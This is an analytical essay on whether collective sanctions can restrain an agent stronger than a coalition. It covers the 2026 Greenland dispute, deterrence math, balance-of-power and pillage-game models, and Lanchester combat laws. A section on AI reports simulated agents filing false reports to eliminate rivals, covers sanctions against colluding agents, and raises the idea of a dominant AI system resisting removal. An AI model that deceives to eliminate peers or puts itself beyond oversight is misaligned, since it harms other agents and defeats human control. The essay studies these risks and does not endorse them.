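# Whether collective sanctions can discipline an agent stronger than the coalition

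## What it means to be stronger than the coalition

A collective sanction is a penalty that a group imposes on a member for breaking its rules. Most groups that use them are far stronger than any single member, so nobody needs to ask whether they can carry them out. The question does arise among states, where one country may have more soldiers, money or weapons than the neighbours who object to its conduct. It has also begun to come up in work on AI, because one system may come to outperform all the others around it.

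The dispute over Greenland in 2026 is a recent case. Greenland is a semi-autonomous territory of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States, and President Donald Trump had repeatedly threatened to take control of it. In January Denmark and seven other European countries sent a small group of military personnel to the island. Officially they went for an exercise, but Cook (2026) reported in *EU seeks to reassure a Trump-rattled Greenland* that the intention was to show support for Greenland's sovereignty. Trump then threatened tariffs on all eight countries, which DW (2026) listed as Germany, Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Britain and Norway. The tariffs would start at 10% in February and rise to 25% in June unless the eight negotiated a transfer of the island. On 21 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States would be "frankly unstoppable"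 if it used force, but that he would not use it. Boak, Weissert and Madhani (2026) reported in *Trump seems to be changing his mind on Greenland* that he dropped the tariff threat the same day.

The small European contingent could hardly have held the island against an American landing. But the Europeans could have retaliated economically through the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023 that lets the EU answer economic pressure with countermeasures in services, procurement and investment. Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) treats the American restraint as a sign that the law can deter. The evidence for this is thin. Boak and colleagues also report that financial markets had fallen sharply on the tariff threat, that some American officials feared for other foreign policy goals, and that NATO members had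 discussed a compromise with more American bases on the island. The EU had not used the law, and any of these other factors may have influenced the Americans more.

The settlement was mixed too. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* that the agreement the three governments signed on 22 September stops short of the takeover Trump had called for. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and territorial integrity, but also gives the stronger side a good part of what it said it needed. According to Grieshaber (2026), in *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*, it lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik, set up "defense areas" at two named sites and add more later. The agreement still needed parliamentary approval in Denmark when the leaders signed it.

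An agent may be a person, a state, a firm or an AI system. A norm is a shared rule about acceptable behaviour, here the rule that states do not take each other's territory. A sanction is a penalty that others impose for breaking a norm, whether by force, by damage or by withdrawing cooperation. Agents follow some norms out of habit or conviction, but one with no wish to comply will do so only from fear of the consequences. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought all promises worked this way, writing in *Leviathan* that they bind people only "from fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". The coalition is the group of agents that act together to enforce the norm, which may be smaller than the group that could. The strongest agent is the most powerful one in the system, though it may not be stronger than all the others combined.

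### When a threat of punishment deters

A threat works on a calculating agent when breaking the norm would leave it worse off than keeping it. Let *G* be what the agent gains by the violation, *C* what the punishment would cost it, and *p* the probability, as the agent itself judges it, that the punishment will come. The threat deters if

*p* × *C* > *G*

If the agent would gain 10 by acting and lose 40 if punished, it holds back as long as it believes the chance of punishment is above one in four.

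Punishing a violator harms the punishers by some amount, *K*, and brings them a benefit, *B*, usually by preventing later violations. They have reason to go through with it only if *B* > *K*. If the violator concludes that *K* is larger than *B*, it will put *p* close to zero, and then even an enormous *C* will not deter it. The Washington think tank Brookings made a similar point when it said that part of the answer on Greenland lay in how steadfastly Europe would create, or at least threaten, painful economic consequences for the United States.

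Strength helps a violator with every term except the gain itself. A strong agent can withstand a punishment that would ruin a weak one, which lowers *C*. It can block the punishment, which lowers *p*. It can also retaliate against whoever takes part, which raises *K*, as Trump's tariff threat did. Sending a few soldiers to Greenland had cost the eight countries very little, but after the threat they faced a tax on their exports to the American market for having sent them.

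However, the economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener badly, provided the other side believes it. Punishers therefore have a reason to bind themselves in advance to punish even when *K* exceeds *B*. The violator can bind itself too, and a commitment race may follow, in which each side tries to make its threat irrevocable first.

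The formula also assumes that an agent escapes punishment by complying. Schelling insists on this point in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the book: the pain has to depend on the victim's behaviour, and the victim needs some assurance that giving way will spare it. If a compliant agent still faces a probability *q* of punishment, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*. Take the same gain of 10 and cost of 40, and suppose violators are punished half the time but innocent agents are punished three times in ten. The threat is then worth 0.2 × 40, or 8, which is less than the gain, so the agent does better to break the norm. A coalition that wants to restrain a strong agent therefore has to convince it that compliance will be spared as well as that violations will be punished, because an agent that expects the same punishment either way has no reason to comply.

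### Stronger than whom?

People who call an agent too strong to punish may mean any of three things. Suppose a system has seven agents, one with 40 units of strength and six with 10 each, and assume for now that strengths add up.

The strongest agent has 40 units of strength, four times as many as any of its neighbours, so none of them could resist it alone. All six neighbours together have 60, so it loses if they all take part.

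Now suppose that only three of the six members turn up. The coalition has 30 units and the strongest agent beats it, although the agent is no stronger than before. Four members would only match it, so the coalition needs five. Recruiting them is hard because every member would like the others to carry the burden, and a member who doubts that a fifth will come has good reason to stay at home. An agent may therefore look invincible because it beats the members who turn up, even though the full coalition could beat it.

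Finally, suppose the strongest agent grows to 70 while the others stay at 10 each. Even if all the others join the coalition, it has only 60, and there is no one left to recruit. The strongest agent is now stronger than everyone else combined. It holds more than half of all the resources in the system, which is the threshold that matters in formal models of the balance of power.

These cases call for different remedies. Effort spent on holding the six together can lead to victory over an agent with 40 units but not over one with 70, against which the coalition needs a sanction that works without winning. Trump's "unstoppable" could refer to either case. It was surely true against the eight countries' small contingent on the island, but we can infer little from it about what all the states with a stake in secure borders could have done together, and even less about trade, where the balance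 of strength may differ from the military one.

Countries that could join a coalition often fail to do so because of procedure as much as a lack of courage. The EU has 27 members and a very large market, but its Anti-Coercion Instrument needs a majority of member governments in the Council just to recognise that coercion is taking place. Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* argues that political hesitation can therefore stop the process before any countermeasure is considered. It proposes letting the European Commission make that finding and leaving the response to the member states. Britain and Norway, two of the eight countries under threat, are outside the EU and have no vote on the finding or the response.

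The case of 70 against 60 hardly ever arises among individual human beings. Hobbes built his political theory on the observation that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. Even the strongest man has to sleep, and a handful of neighbours can overpower him. But Hobbes's allies unite because they share a danger, so an agent that threatens only one neighbour at a time may never face them. His argument also depends on people being roughly equal in body and mind. Nothing guarantees such equality among states, which differ in size by orders of magnitude, or among machines.

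### Brute force and the power to hurt

So far, being stronger has meant being able to win. Schelling calls this ability brute force and distinguishes it from the power to hurt. An agent uses brute force to take what it wants, or keep what it has, whatever the other side prefers. The power to hurt works indirectly, when the other side chooses to give way to avoid pain.

How much brute force a side needs depends on how much its opponent has, so opposing strengths can cancel out, but the ability to inflict pain does not cancel in this way. If two countries can each destroy the other's cities, each keeps that ability even though the other has it too. Two sides can hurt each other even though they cannot both win, and a side that is certain to lose may still be able to make the winner regret the fight.

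In the earlier example, an agent with 70 units faces six others with 60 between them. If it goes to war for a territory worth 10 to it, it can win, but the six might do 15 worth of damage to its cities and factories before they lose. If it thinks the probability of that damage is above two thirds, the expected damage exceeds the value of the territory and it does better not to attack, so the six can deter it even though they could not defeat it.

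For most of history, it was hard to hurt an enemy decisively without first defeating its army. In the First World War, the Allies could not inflict decisive suffering on the German population until they had beaten the German army, and the Germans faced the same obstacle in France. Schelling called military victory "the price of admission" to the power to hurt. Jewish insurgents in Palestine in the late 1940s were one exception. They could not expel the British, but they could cause enough pain and frustration to influence the British decision. Nuclear weapons let the great powers hurt one another without winning first. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted the Soviet Union might destroy people and buildings in Hawaii or Chicago, though nobody believed it could take either place.

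The power to hurt also has weaknesses. The stronger side may destroy it before the weaker side can use it. Schelling remarks that when two gunfighters can each kill the other, only the slower one need die. The punishers also have the least reason to act here, because retaliation after an attack saves nothing and may invite more pain, so a violator may doubt that they will go through with it. Finally, the target must have something to lose and must care about losing it, just as a driver can claim the right of way by risking a collision only if someone is in the other car.

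### Ways to sanction and ways to escape

A coalition can punish the strongest agent in three ways. It can defeat the agent, which takes superior strength. It can damage the agent, which takes only the reach to hurt it and the will to do so. Or it can withhold something the agent needs, such as trade, money, supplies or recognition, which takes neither strength nor reach but works only if the agent depends on the others. In practice these methods overlap. Schelling notes that it was never quite clear whether the naval blockades of the two world wars were meant to make the war unendurable for civilians or to starve the enemy's forces of supplies.

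A coalition and a stronger agent can depend on each other. American companies hold the largest stock of foreign direct investment in the EU, so restrictions there would hurt them. But the United States supplied nearly 60% of the EU's imports of liquefied natural gas in 2025, and Chatham House judged that Washington still had more economic leverage.

The strongest agent can escape collective sanctions by growing or by dividing the coalition. If it grows from 40 units to 70, the coalition can no longer defeat it, and it may stop needing what the others supply. It can also divide the coalition without growing, by buying off some members and frightening others until only three of the six remain. Division works better against defeat or an embargo than against a threat of damage, because a single member with destructive enough weapons can make that threat alone.

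### Why the question arises for AI

Developers now deploy AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, in places where they compete with other owners' agents. Some researchers hope that such agents could police one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated three such settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. In each, agents could report a rival for breaking the norms, and under the simplest rule any report led to the rival's removal. Half the agents were language models trained on bad advice and insecure code or prompted to win by any means. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the models trained on bad data filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although they had not been taught to do so. The rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones, which means that *q*, in the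 notation above, had risen almost to *p*. A better rule, which scored each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports increasingly heavily, halved the rate of wrongful removals while catching the same share of bad agents.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the logic of the deterrence condition to AI agents that collude. The sanctions it covers include cutting an agent's communication channels, revoking its tool access and excluding it from the network where it deals with others.

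Both proposals rely on someone who controls the environment and can carry out the sanction. In the simulations, an agent that the platform removes earns nothing afterward and cannot resist. A system with a large enough lead over its rivals might be able to resist. It might keep its access whatever the others report, or do without them. Its weaker peers would then be in the same position as the six agents facing one with 70 units.

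## The majority-of-resources threshold in models of the balance of power

The agent with 70 units was too strong for its six neighbours even when all of them joined the coalition. Political scientists study this problem as the balance of power. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, start from Quincy Wright's 1942 definition, in which the balance keeps every state convinced that an aggressor would meet "an invincible combination of the others". The other states would then be sanctioning the aggressor collectively by defeating it. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook had argued in a 1986 article, *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, and again in 1987, that whether such a combination is available depends on whether one state holds half of all resources and whether each of the others can make itself needed.

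### The rules of the model

The model contains a fixed number of states and a fixed quantity of one resource, which represents a mix of territory, population and wealth. States can divide the resource as finely as they like, and they can give it away or seize it. A state's strength equals the number of units it holds, and allies add their units together. When two sides fight, the side with more units always wins and takes everything the loser had. If the sides are equal, neither can win. Every state knows what every other state holds, and no higher authority enforces promises.

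Each state wants as many units as it can get, but it puts survival first and will not accept a gain that later leads to its own elimination. A state is eliminated when it has no units left. No state will therefore help a partner grow past half of the total, because the partner could then defeat all the others combined and would no longer need allies.

*R* is the total resources of all the states. A coalition is winning if it holds more than *R*/2. A single state with more than *R*/2 is predominant, and a state with exactly *R*/2 is near-predominant. In the examples below, *R* is 300, so a winning coalition needs more than 150.

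### Threats and counterthreats

A threat is a proposal by a winning coalition to take resources from states outside it so that every member ends up with more. Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have 75 units each. A, B and C can threaten D by proposing to split its 75 units equally, which would leave them with 100 each.

D can reply with a counterthreat, which is a rival proposal that gives some of the attackers more than the first proposal did and has backers strong enough to carry it out. D might offer A and B 125 units each, at the expense of C, and keep 50. A and B would prefer 125 to 100, and with D they have 225 units against C's 75.

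A counterthreat helps D only if it is viable, meaning that the states it would hurt cannot respond with another proposal that eliminates D. D's new partners must also have a reason to keep it, as A and B do in this example. They have exactly 150 units between them, so without D they could only tie. After the division they would hold 125 each and D would hold 50, and either could still form a majority with D against the other. If A and B could win without D, they would do better to divide its units too.

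A state in D's position is essential, meaning that it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would stop winning if any one member left. When resources total 300, a state is essential if some group of other states holds 150 or less without it and more than 150 with it.

### Which states can survive

Theorem 1 of the model is that every state can survive if and only if every state is essential. Niou and his co-authors call this condition system stability, which Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define as a situation in which no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty.

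An inessential state cannot survive, because any winning coalition that includes it would also win without it. Its partners lose nothing by dropping it and can gain its resources by attacking it. Promising help does not protect it, since its help changes no outcome. An essential state can always find some group that needs it to win. If one coalition threatens it, it can bid for the support of another, whose members cannot drop it without losing their majority. It is also safer because states fear a predominant partner and so will not join an attack that would give one of the attackers more than half of all resources.

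In a system of five states with holdings of (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), the largest state can pass 150 with any one partner. If it joins a state holding 40, for instance, neither can leave without ending the majority. So all five states are essential, and all five can survive. The four smaller states hold 180 units together and could also defeat the largest, but only if all four took part. If either state holding 40 did not join, the other three would have 140.

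The outcome is different with (110, 100, 80, 10). Any two of the three larger states form a winning coalition, and the state with 10 units adds nothing to any of them. If the states with 110 and 80 threaten it, appealing to the state with 100 doesn't help, because together they have only 110 against 190. Trying to win over one of the attackers doesn't help either, because the state with 80 can already win alongside the state with 100, and the two have no reason to give resources to a third member. The three larger states can therefore divide the 10 units among themselves without any of them coming near 150.

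This state's survival depends not on its size alone but on whether it can supply the units that another state or coalition needs for a majority. In a system of (145, 100, 45, 10), the smallest state also has 10 units, but it is essential because it can raise the largest state's 145 units to 155, a majority of the 300 total.

In the third case, (160, 50, 50, 40), the first state is predominant. It forms a winning coalition by itself, so none of the others is essential. Even in perfect solidarity, the other three have only 140 of the 300 units, so they cannot make a counterthreat, which requires a majority. Giving the first state some of their resources would protect them only temporarily, since it can take whatever they keep.

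### Why only an exact half is stable

Even if every state in a system survives, large amounts of resources may still pass from one state to another. Niou and Ordeshook therefore define a stricter condition, resource stability, under which no state can expect to gain or lose resources. They prove (Theorem 2) that a distribution is resource stable only if one state holds exactly half of the total.

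The system (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) shows why. Suppose the largest state and one of the states with 50 units threaten the other state with 50, and propose to share its units equally. The attackers would then have 145 and 75. But the victim can give 30 units to the largest state at once, which leaves the holdings at (150, 50, 20, 40, 40). The largest state gets more than its ally had offered, without a war. The victim loses most of its units but survives.

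After the transfer, no state can make a further move. The four smaller states have 150 units between them, which is enough to tie with the largest but not to defeat it. If the largest attacks one of them, the other three must all help the victim, because any conquest would make the attacker predominant and they would be next. The largest cannot recruit an accomplice either. The two would have to agree on how to divide the spoils, and if the largest received even one unit, it would pass 150 and become predominant. If the largest received nothing, it would have no reason to take part.

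The distribution of resources is stable only when one state holds exactly half. If a state holds more than half, it can take the rest. If every state holds less than half, some of them can always form a winning coalition against others, who must give up resources to save themselves.

One state alone cannot always secure its safety by transferring resources to another. When four states have 75 units each, a victim would have to hand over everything it had to raise another state to 150, so it has to offer more than the attackers do instead. An inessential state can never make the transfer and still have units left. If it had more than enough units to bring the largest state up to half of the total, it could also have carried that state past half, which would have made it essential.

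The two theorems give the weaker states little protection. When the strongest state is below the threshold, the others' fear for their own survival stops it from eliminating anyone, but not from extracting 30 units by a threat, and no state punishes it for doing so. In the model, the balance of power therefore enforces a norm against annihilating other states but not one against taking their territory, and only limits how much the strongest can take. The settlement over Greenland similarly left Danish sovereignty intact and gave the United States new defence areas, though the Americans' reasons for holding back were surely different.

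### When no one can rely on promises

The 1986 argument is about what coalitions could propose to one another. It deals less with the order in which states act, or with whether an ally will keep its word once fighting starts. Other models, the first from the same years, treat these matters as a noncooperative game, in which states move in sequence and each keeps a promise only if doing so still serves its interest when the time comes.

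Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, used a game of this kind and found that systems with two to five states can be stable, and that three is the most stable number. Some distributions lead to peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these are unequal, which agrees with Theorem 2.

In Wagner's model, a state attacked by two others survives because its attackers cannot trust each other. The victim can concentrate its forces on one attacker and let the other take its resources unopposed. The unopposed attacker then grows quickly, and the opposed attacker must change sides and join the victim before its rival passes *R*/2, or it will soon face a predominant state alone. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the other takes to redirect its forces. Wagner suggests the quarrel between the United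 States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible real case.

The transfer that saves the victim in Niou and Ordeshook's model can also help it in Wagner's. Robert Powell and Niou both pointed out to Wagner that the victim would lose less if it immediately gave the unopposed attacker just enough to reach *R*/2. But this works only if the transfer is complete before the other attacker can respond. If that attacker can make a counter-offer, it and the victim will both prefer to join forces against the intended recipient. The theorem about a state with exactly half the resources therefore depends on who can act first, which cannot be inferred from the distribution of resources alone.

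Wagner also concludes that an increased ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability, even though enforceable agreements are usually seen as the basis of peace. Attackers can make such agreements too. If two states with 100 units each could bind themselves to split a third state's 100 units evenly at every stage, they could eliminate it and finish with 150 each without either ever getting ahead of the other. Binding agreements would make a coalition's threat of punishment credible, but they would also make it safe for states to conspire.

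Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, rebuilt their theory without outside enforcement of agreements. They claim only that a balance of power secures every state's sovereignty in at least one possible world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. This result is useful against the view that anarchy must end in conquest, but it does not establish that real systems work this way, or even that states in the model have no other reasonable way to behave.

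In *Realism versus neoliberalism*, Niou and Ordeshook then used the same approach to distinguish a balance of power from collective security, which people often confuse. The difference lies in the strategies that states follow. Under a balance of power, a state will join a profitable attack if the attack does not endanger it. Under collective security, states refrain from threats and unite against any state that makes one. Collective security is much closer to the enforcement of a norm, because states act against the aggressor for what it has done, whether or not they were its target.

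Their 1994 article on alliances applies this idea to smaller groups. It defines an alliance as a set of states that agree not to attack one another and to punish any member that defects. Since no court enforces the agreement, a member will punish a defector only if it expects to do worse by shirking, for example because the others would then punish it as well.

Such a duty can make punishment of a violator more likely, which matters a great deal below the threshold. In the system (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), the four smaller states can defeat the largest only if none of them defects, so a rule against defection may decide the outcome. The rule cannot help the three smaller states in (160, 50, 50, 40), which lose even if none of them defects.

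### Pillage games and the jungle

Economists have found a similar threshold. Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, analysed a game in which each player's votes equal its wealth and any coalition with more than half the wealth can take everything. The core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition can challenge, contains only those in which one player owns everything or two players own half each.

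The game has a larger group of outcomes that hold up when players consider what would follow a challenge. This group includes every division in which one player has exactly half. In (150, 80, 70), for example, the first two players could rob the third, but if the first gained anything, it could then rob the second, so the second has good reason to refuse. Theorem 2 relies on the same reasoning, applied to states instead of property.

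Jordan also finds a kind of stability that Theorem 2 excludes. Divisions that split everything equally among two, four, eight or any other power-of-two number of players belong to the same group. If four players have 75 each, any three could rob the fourth and have 100 each. But two of the three could then rob their partner and finish with 150 each. Each of the three fears being that partner, so they leave the fourth player alone, even though no player holds close to half the total.

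Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, extended this to a class of pillage games, meant as a model of Hobbes's anarchy. In these games, any coalition can rob a less powerful one, at no cost and with certainty. The definition of power can vary between games, so one can see how much of the threshold comes from equating power with wealth.

In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) define an agent's power as its wealth plus a personal strength that nobody can take away. An agent that owns everything is then safe only if its power is at least as great as the combined personal strength of the others. Suppose three agents have a personal strength of 400 each and total wealth is 300. The owner of everything has a power of 700, but the other two have 800 and can overthrow it. If personal strength is only 200 each, the owner has 500 against 400 and is secure. Hobbes's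 observation about the strongest man fits the first case, since he may seize his neighbours' goods but not their personal strength.

Overthrowing an owner can still leave some agents unsafe. In the three-agent game where no owner is secure, the only possible stable outcomes split the wealth equally between two agents and leave the third with nothing. For some combinations of personal strengths, no set of stable outcomes exists.

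In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, Jordan and Obadia go further by making the larger coalition more powerful regardless of wealth, which only breaks ties between coalitions of equal size. Three poor agents with 50, 50 and 40 units can therefore rob a rich one with 160, so holding half of the wealth no longer has any special significance. Half matters in the Niou–Ordeshook model because a state's power consists entirely of things that others can take.

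*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes a society without coalitions, in which agents have a fixed ranking of strength and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one at no cost. The strongest agent picks the goods it likes best, the next strongest picks from what remains, and so on down the ranking. If the goods are houses and each agent can use only one, the strongest gets its favourite and the weakest gets the last one left.

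In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, the strongest agent is restrained only by a limit on how much each agent can consume. They acknowledge that without this limit the strongest agent would get everything, even if it began with less than a majority of resources. A state with 61 units could rob four others with about 60 each, one after another, because none of them could call on the rest. If weaker agents can combine, an agent must be stronger than all the others together to do this, not just the strongest.

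The strongest agent may enforce rules on others even if nobody can punish it. *The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) adds a cost of theft to the jungle model. In its example, two agents have 100 units each and could have 110 each if they cooperated. The stronger one prefers to steal 80 units at a cost of 40, which leaves it with 140, so they do not cooperate. When there is a third agent more powerful than both, it takes 40 from each, leaving them with 70 each after they cooperate. The middle agent could still rob the weakest, but an agent that has stolen costs less to rob, so the most powerful agent would then take 120 from it alone and leave it with much less than 70.

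A stronger agent stops the two weaker ones from stealing from each other by making theft unprofitable. But it still takes 40 units from each of them, and no one can apply the rule to it. Anderlini and colleagues therefore describe how a dominant agent keeps order, not how a coalition could discipline that agent.

### What makes the threshold so sharp

In the Niou–Ordeshook model, if four states have resources of (149, 51, 50, 50), every state is essential and can survive. If two of the smaller states each lose one unit to the largest, it has 151 of the 300 units and can eliminate all the others. A real balance of power is unlikely to tip so abruptly, and it does so in the model because of several assumptions.

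These models assume that the larger side always wins, however slim its advantage, and that allies pool their strength perfectly. If victory is uncertain or allied forces fight less well together than apart, a lead of 151 to 149 is no longer decisive. Uncertainty may also weaken the rule that survival comes first. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) finds that, in a three-agent model where chance affects each conflict, coalitions can form even though their members foresee that they will turn on each other after a success. A weaker agent may therefore help create a danger that the states in Niou and Ordeshook's model would always refuse to create.

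The model also assumes that the winner of a war loses nothing in the fight and immediately adds every captured unit to its own strength, so a lead of one unit grows until the leader owns everything. A state with 160 units might reconsider attacking the other three if the war would destroy 100 of its units, or if the conquered populations refused to work or fight for it. The games with personal strength show more formally that when part of an agent's power cannot change hands, even an agent that owns everything may remain vulnerable.

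The model fixes total resources, so a state can grow only at another's expense. If economies instead grow at different rates, a state may cross the threshold without attacking anyone, which gives the others a reason to act before it crosses. Ordeshook and colleagues add growth, preventive war, war costs and geography to the theory. The simple version assumes that every state can reach every other, so any state can join any coalition. With distances and borders, some coalitions with a majority of resources may be impossible to assemble, and a state whose resources would make it essential to a majority may have no partner within reach.

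Relaxing these assumptions can raise or lower the threshold. If conquest uses up resources, or if some strength cannot be seized, a coalition may be able to restrain an agent that holds more than half. But the threshold also depends on every state joining in when its survival requires it. If some stay out, an agent with well under half can still win.

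## How the strength of many weaker agents adds up

In the Niou–Ordeshook model, the larger side always wins and allies' strengths add up. But the smaller side sometimes wins real fights, and ten fighters may be worth more or less than ten times one fighter, depending on how they fight.

### When the stronger side only probably wins

Economists describe uncertain fights with a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of the two sides into each side's chance of winning. Let *C* now stand for the strength of the coalition and *L* for that of the strongest agent. In the most common version, the coalition wins with probability

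*C*ᵐ / (*C*ᵐ + *L*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how much strength affects the outcome. If the coalition has 40 units of strength and the agent has 60, the coalition wins 40% of the time when *m* is 1, 31% when it is 2 and about 12% when it is 5. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) explain in *Technologies of Conflict* that the fight becomes a pure lottery as *m* approaches zero, and that the stronger side wins with certainty as *m* approaches infinity.

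The majority threshold applies in this second limit. Close to the threshold, *m* must be very large for the formula to behave like the model. A side with 151 units against 149 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 5, and 99% of the time only when *m* reaches about 345. A state whose share of all resources rises just above half therefore gains very little by it, unless luck plays almost no part.

A coalition may deter a stronger agent even if it would probably lose a fight. Suppose the agent would gain 10 from a violation, whether or not it is then defeated, and would lose 40 if defeated. A coalition that is sure to fight deters the agent if its chance of winning is above 25%, so a 40% chance is enough but a 12% chance is not.

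The formula also extends to more than two contestants, so it can be used to calculate how much weaker agents gain by fighting together. Suppose an agent with 70 units and six others with 10 each all fight for themselves. When *m* is 1, the chance that one of the six wins is 46%, the same as if they had fought as one side with 60 units. When *m* is 2, the chance is 11% if they fight separately and 42% if they fight together.

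Jia and Skaperdas describe other versions. One gives extra weight to a side with an advantage such as a defensive position. If the coalition's 40 units count double because it is defending, its chance of winning rises from 40% to 57% when *m* is 1. Another version uses the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio, so 110 units against 100 have the same odds as 20 against 10.

Few researchers have estimated these functions from real wars. Jia and Skaperdas report one related study, by Rotte and Schmidt, of battles since 1600. Superior numbers helped the attacker throughout the period, but better leadership raised its predicted chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and better morale by about 27. Better technology had no clear effect. Military historians scored leadership and morale when they already knew who had won, so hindsight may have inflated those two figures.

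### Lanchester's linear and square laws

A contest success function takes each side's strength as given. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) argued that numbers and quality combine to produce that strength in different ways, depending on the weapons.

In combat with swords and shields, each man usually fights one opponent at a time. Doubling the number of soldiers at one spot does not double the number fighting, because the extra men wait behind the front line. A force's strength is then its numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each fighter, which is Lanchester's linear law.

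With guns, many soldiers can fire at the same target, so each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Suppose *n* weak units face *N* strong ones. Each strong unit destroys *a* weak units per minute, and each weak unit destroys *b* strong ones:

d*n*/d*t* = −*aN* and d*N*/d*t* = −*bn*

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that *bn*² − *aN*² stays constant throughout the battle. The weak units win if it is positive at the start and lose if it is negative. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a force twice the size does twice the damage each minute and also takes the enemy twice as long to destroy.

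A single opponent might be 100 times as effective as one weak unit, for example, because it destroys targets ten times as fast and withstands ten times as much fire. Matching it takes 100 weak units under the linear law but only 10 under the square law, since 10² is 100. But the equations describe averages, and Lanchester warned that they do not hold strictly when numbers are small.

The laws also show that "seven times as strong" is ambiguous. An agent with 70 units may have seven times as many soldiers as a neighbour with 10, all of the same quality. The square law then leaves the majority threshold unchanged, because all six neighbours together still lose (60² is less than 70²). But if the agent is one unit that is seven times as effective as each neighbour, three neighbours can beat it, because 3² is 9, which is more than 7.

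MacKay (2005) points out in *Lanchester combat models* that some military teaching confuses superiority in number with superiority in quality. It counts a tank as, say, 30 soldiers, adds the tanks to the infantry and applies the square law to the total, which squares the tanks' quality along with their number.

### Defeat in detail

The square law favours the many only if they fight at the same time. Ten weak units fighting together can hold the opponent of strength 100 to a draw. If they fight as two groups of five, one after the other, each group has a strength of only 25. In what soldiers call defeat in detail, the opponent beats both groups and still has a strength of 50, so about 71% of its original force survives.

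MacKay gives the general rule that a force fighting in *N* equal parts, one after another, has its strength divided by *N*. Ten units that arrive singly have a strength of 10 instead of 100, and matching the opponent would take 100 of them, the same number as under the linear law. A coalition whose members never act together therefore gains no more from its numbers than swordsmen would, even with modern weapons.

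In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 fights an army of 40,000 and then one of 30,000, all equally well armed. The army of 50,000 has 42% of all the soldiers, but it is an even match for the other two when it fights them separately, because 50² equals 40² plus 30². If the two smaller armies join first, their combined strength is nearly twice that of the army of 50,000.

Weaker agents also inflict heavier losses on a stronger one when they fight together. An agent with 70 units can beat six neighbours with 10 units each, all of the same quality, whether it fights them together or one at a time, but it loses about 34 units in the first case and only about 4 in the second. The Niou–Ordeshook assumption that the winner loses nothing in a conquest is therefore nearly true when an aggressor can isolate its victims, but badly wrong when it has to face them all at once.

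### How well the laws fit real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a recent analysis in which the law fits the battle with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the linear law fits the same battle with an R² of 0.90, and a third law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, fits with 0.94. Because all three laws fit so well, the battle does little to show which is correct.

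Lanchester's laws fit larger land battles poorly. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covers the whole German offensive of 1944–45 and finds that neither law fits. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, examined daily records from Kursk, the German–Soviet battle of 1943. On days when the Soviets had more soldiers relative to the Germans, they also suffered relatively more losses, the opposite of what the square law predicts.

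One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt this explanation. They also found that for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present. This undermines the assumption behind both laws that more soldiers means more shooting.

*The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) divided the Battle of Kursk into four phases and got a much better fit, with an R² of about 0.8. However, the fit improved about equally for all three Lanchester laws, and Pincombe and colleagues note that assuming average losses within each phase did just as well.

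Horwood, MacKay and Price find no square law in air combat either, although that was the use Lanchester had in mind. Their data from several air campaigns instead show a persistent difference between attackers and defenders. MacKay had earlier suggested that the laws were always likely to fit badly, because an army in the continuous slaughter the laws describe cannot keep accurate records.

Fights between groups of animals are a looser test of whether numbers help. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of such fights in animals such as wolves, lions and monkeys. In 25 of them, larger groups won more often than chance would predict. Numbers usually help, but nobody has established that they help as much as the square law implies. Ten units matching an opponent 100 times as effective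 as each of them is a favourable case, and a coalition would be unwise to plan on it.

### Why a coalition may be weaker than the sum of its members

If six neighbours with 10 units each can use only two thirds of their strength, they have 40 usable units and only tie with an agent that has 40. Distance is one cause of such losses. A distant member has to use part of its strength for transport and supply, and it may arrive after the opponent has beaten the others.

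Only one study in the animal review found that smaller groups won more often, and it was of vervet monkeys. Gareta García and colleagues studied four wild groups in South Africa to find out why. Larger groups spread over more ground, and the more scattered of two rival groups was less likely to win. In their mathematical model, the difficulty of gathering a scattered group can cancel the whole advantage of size.

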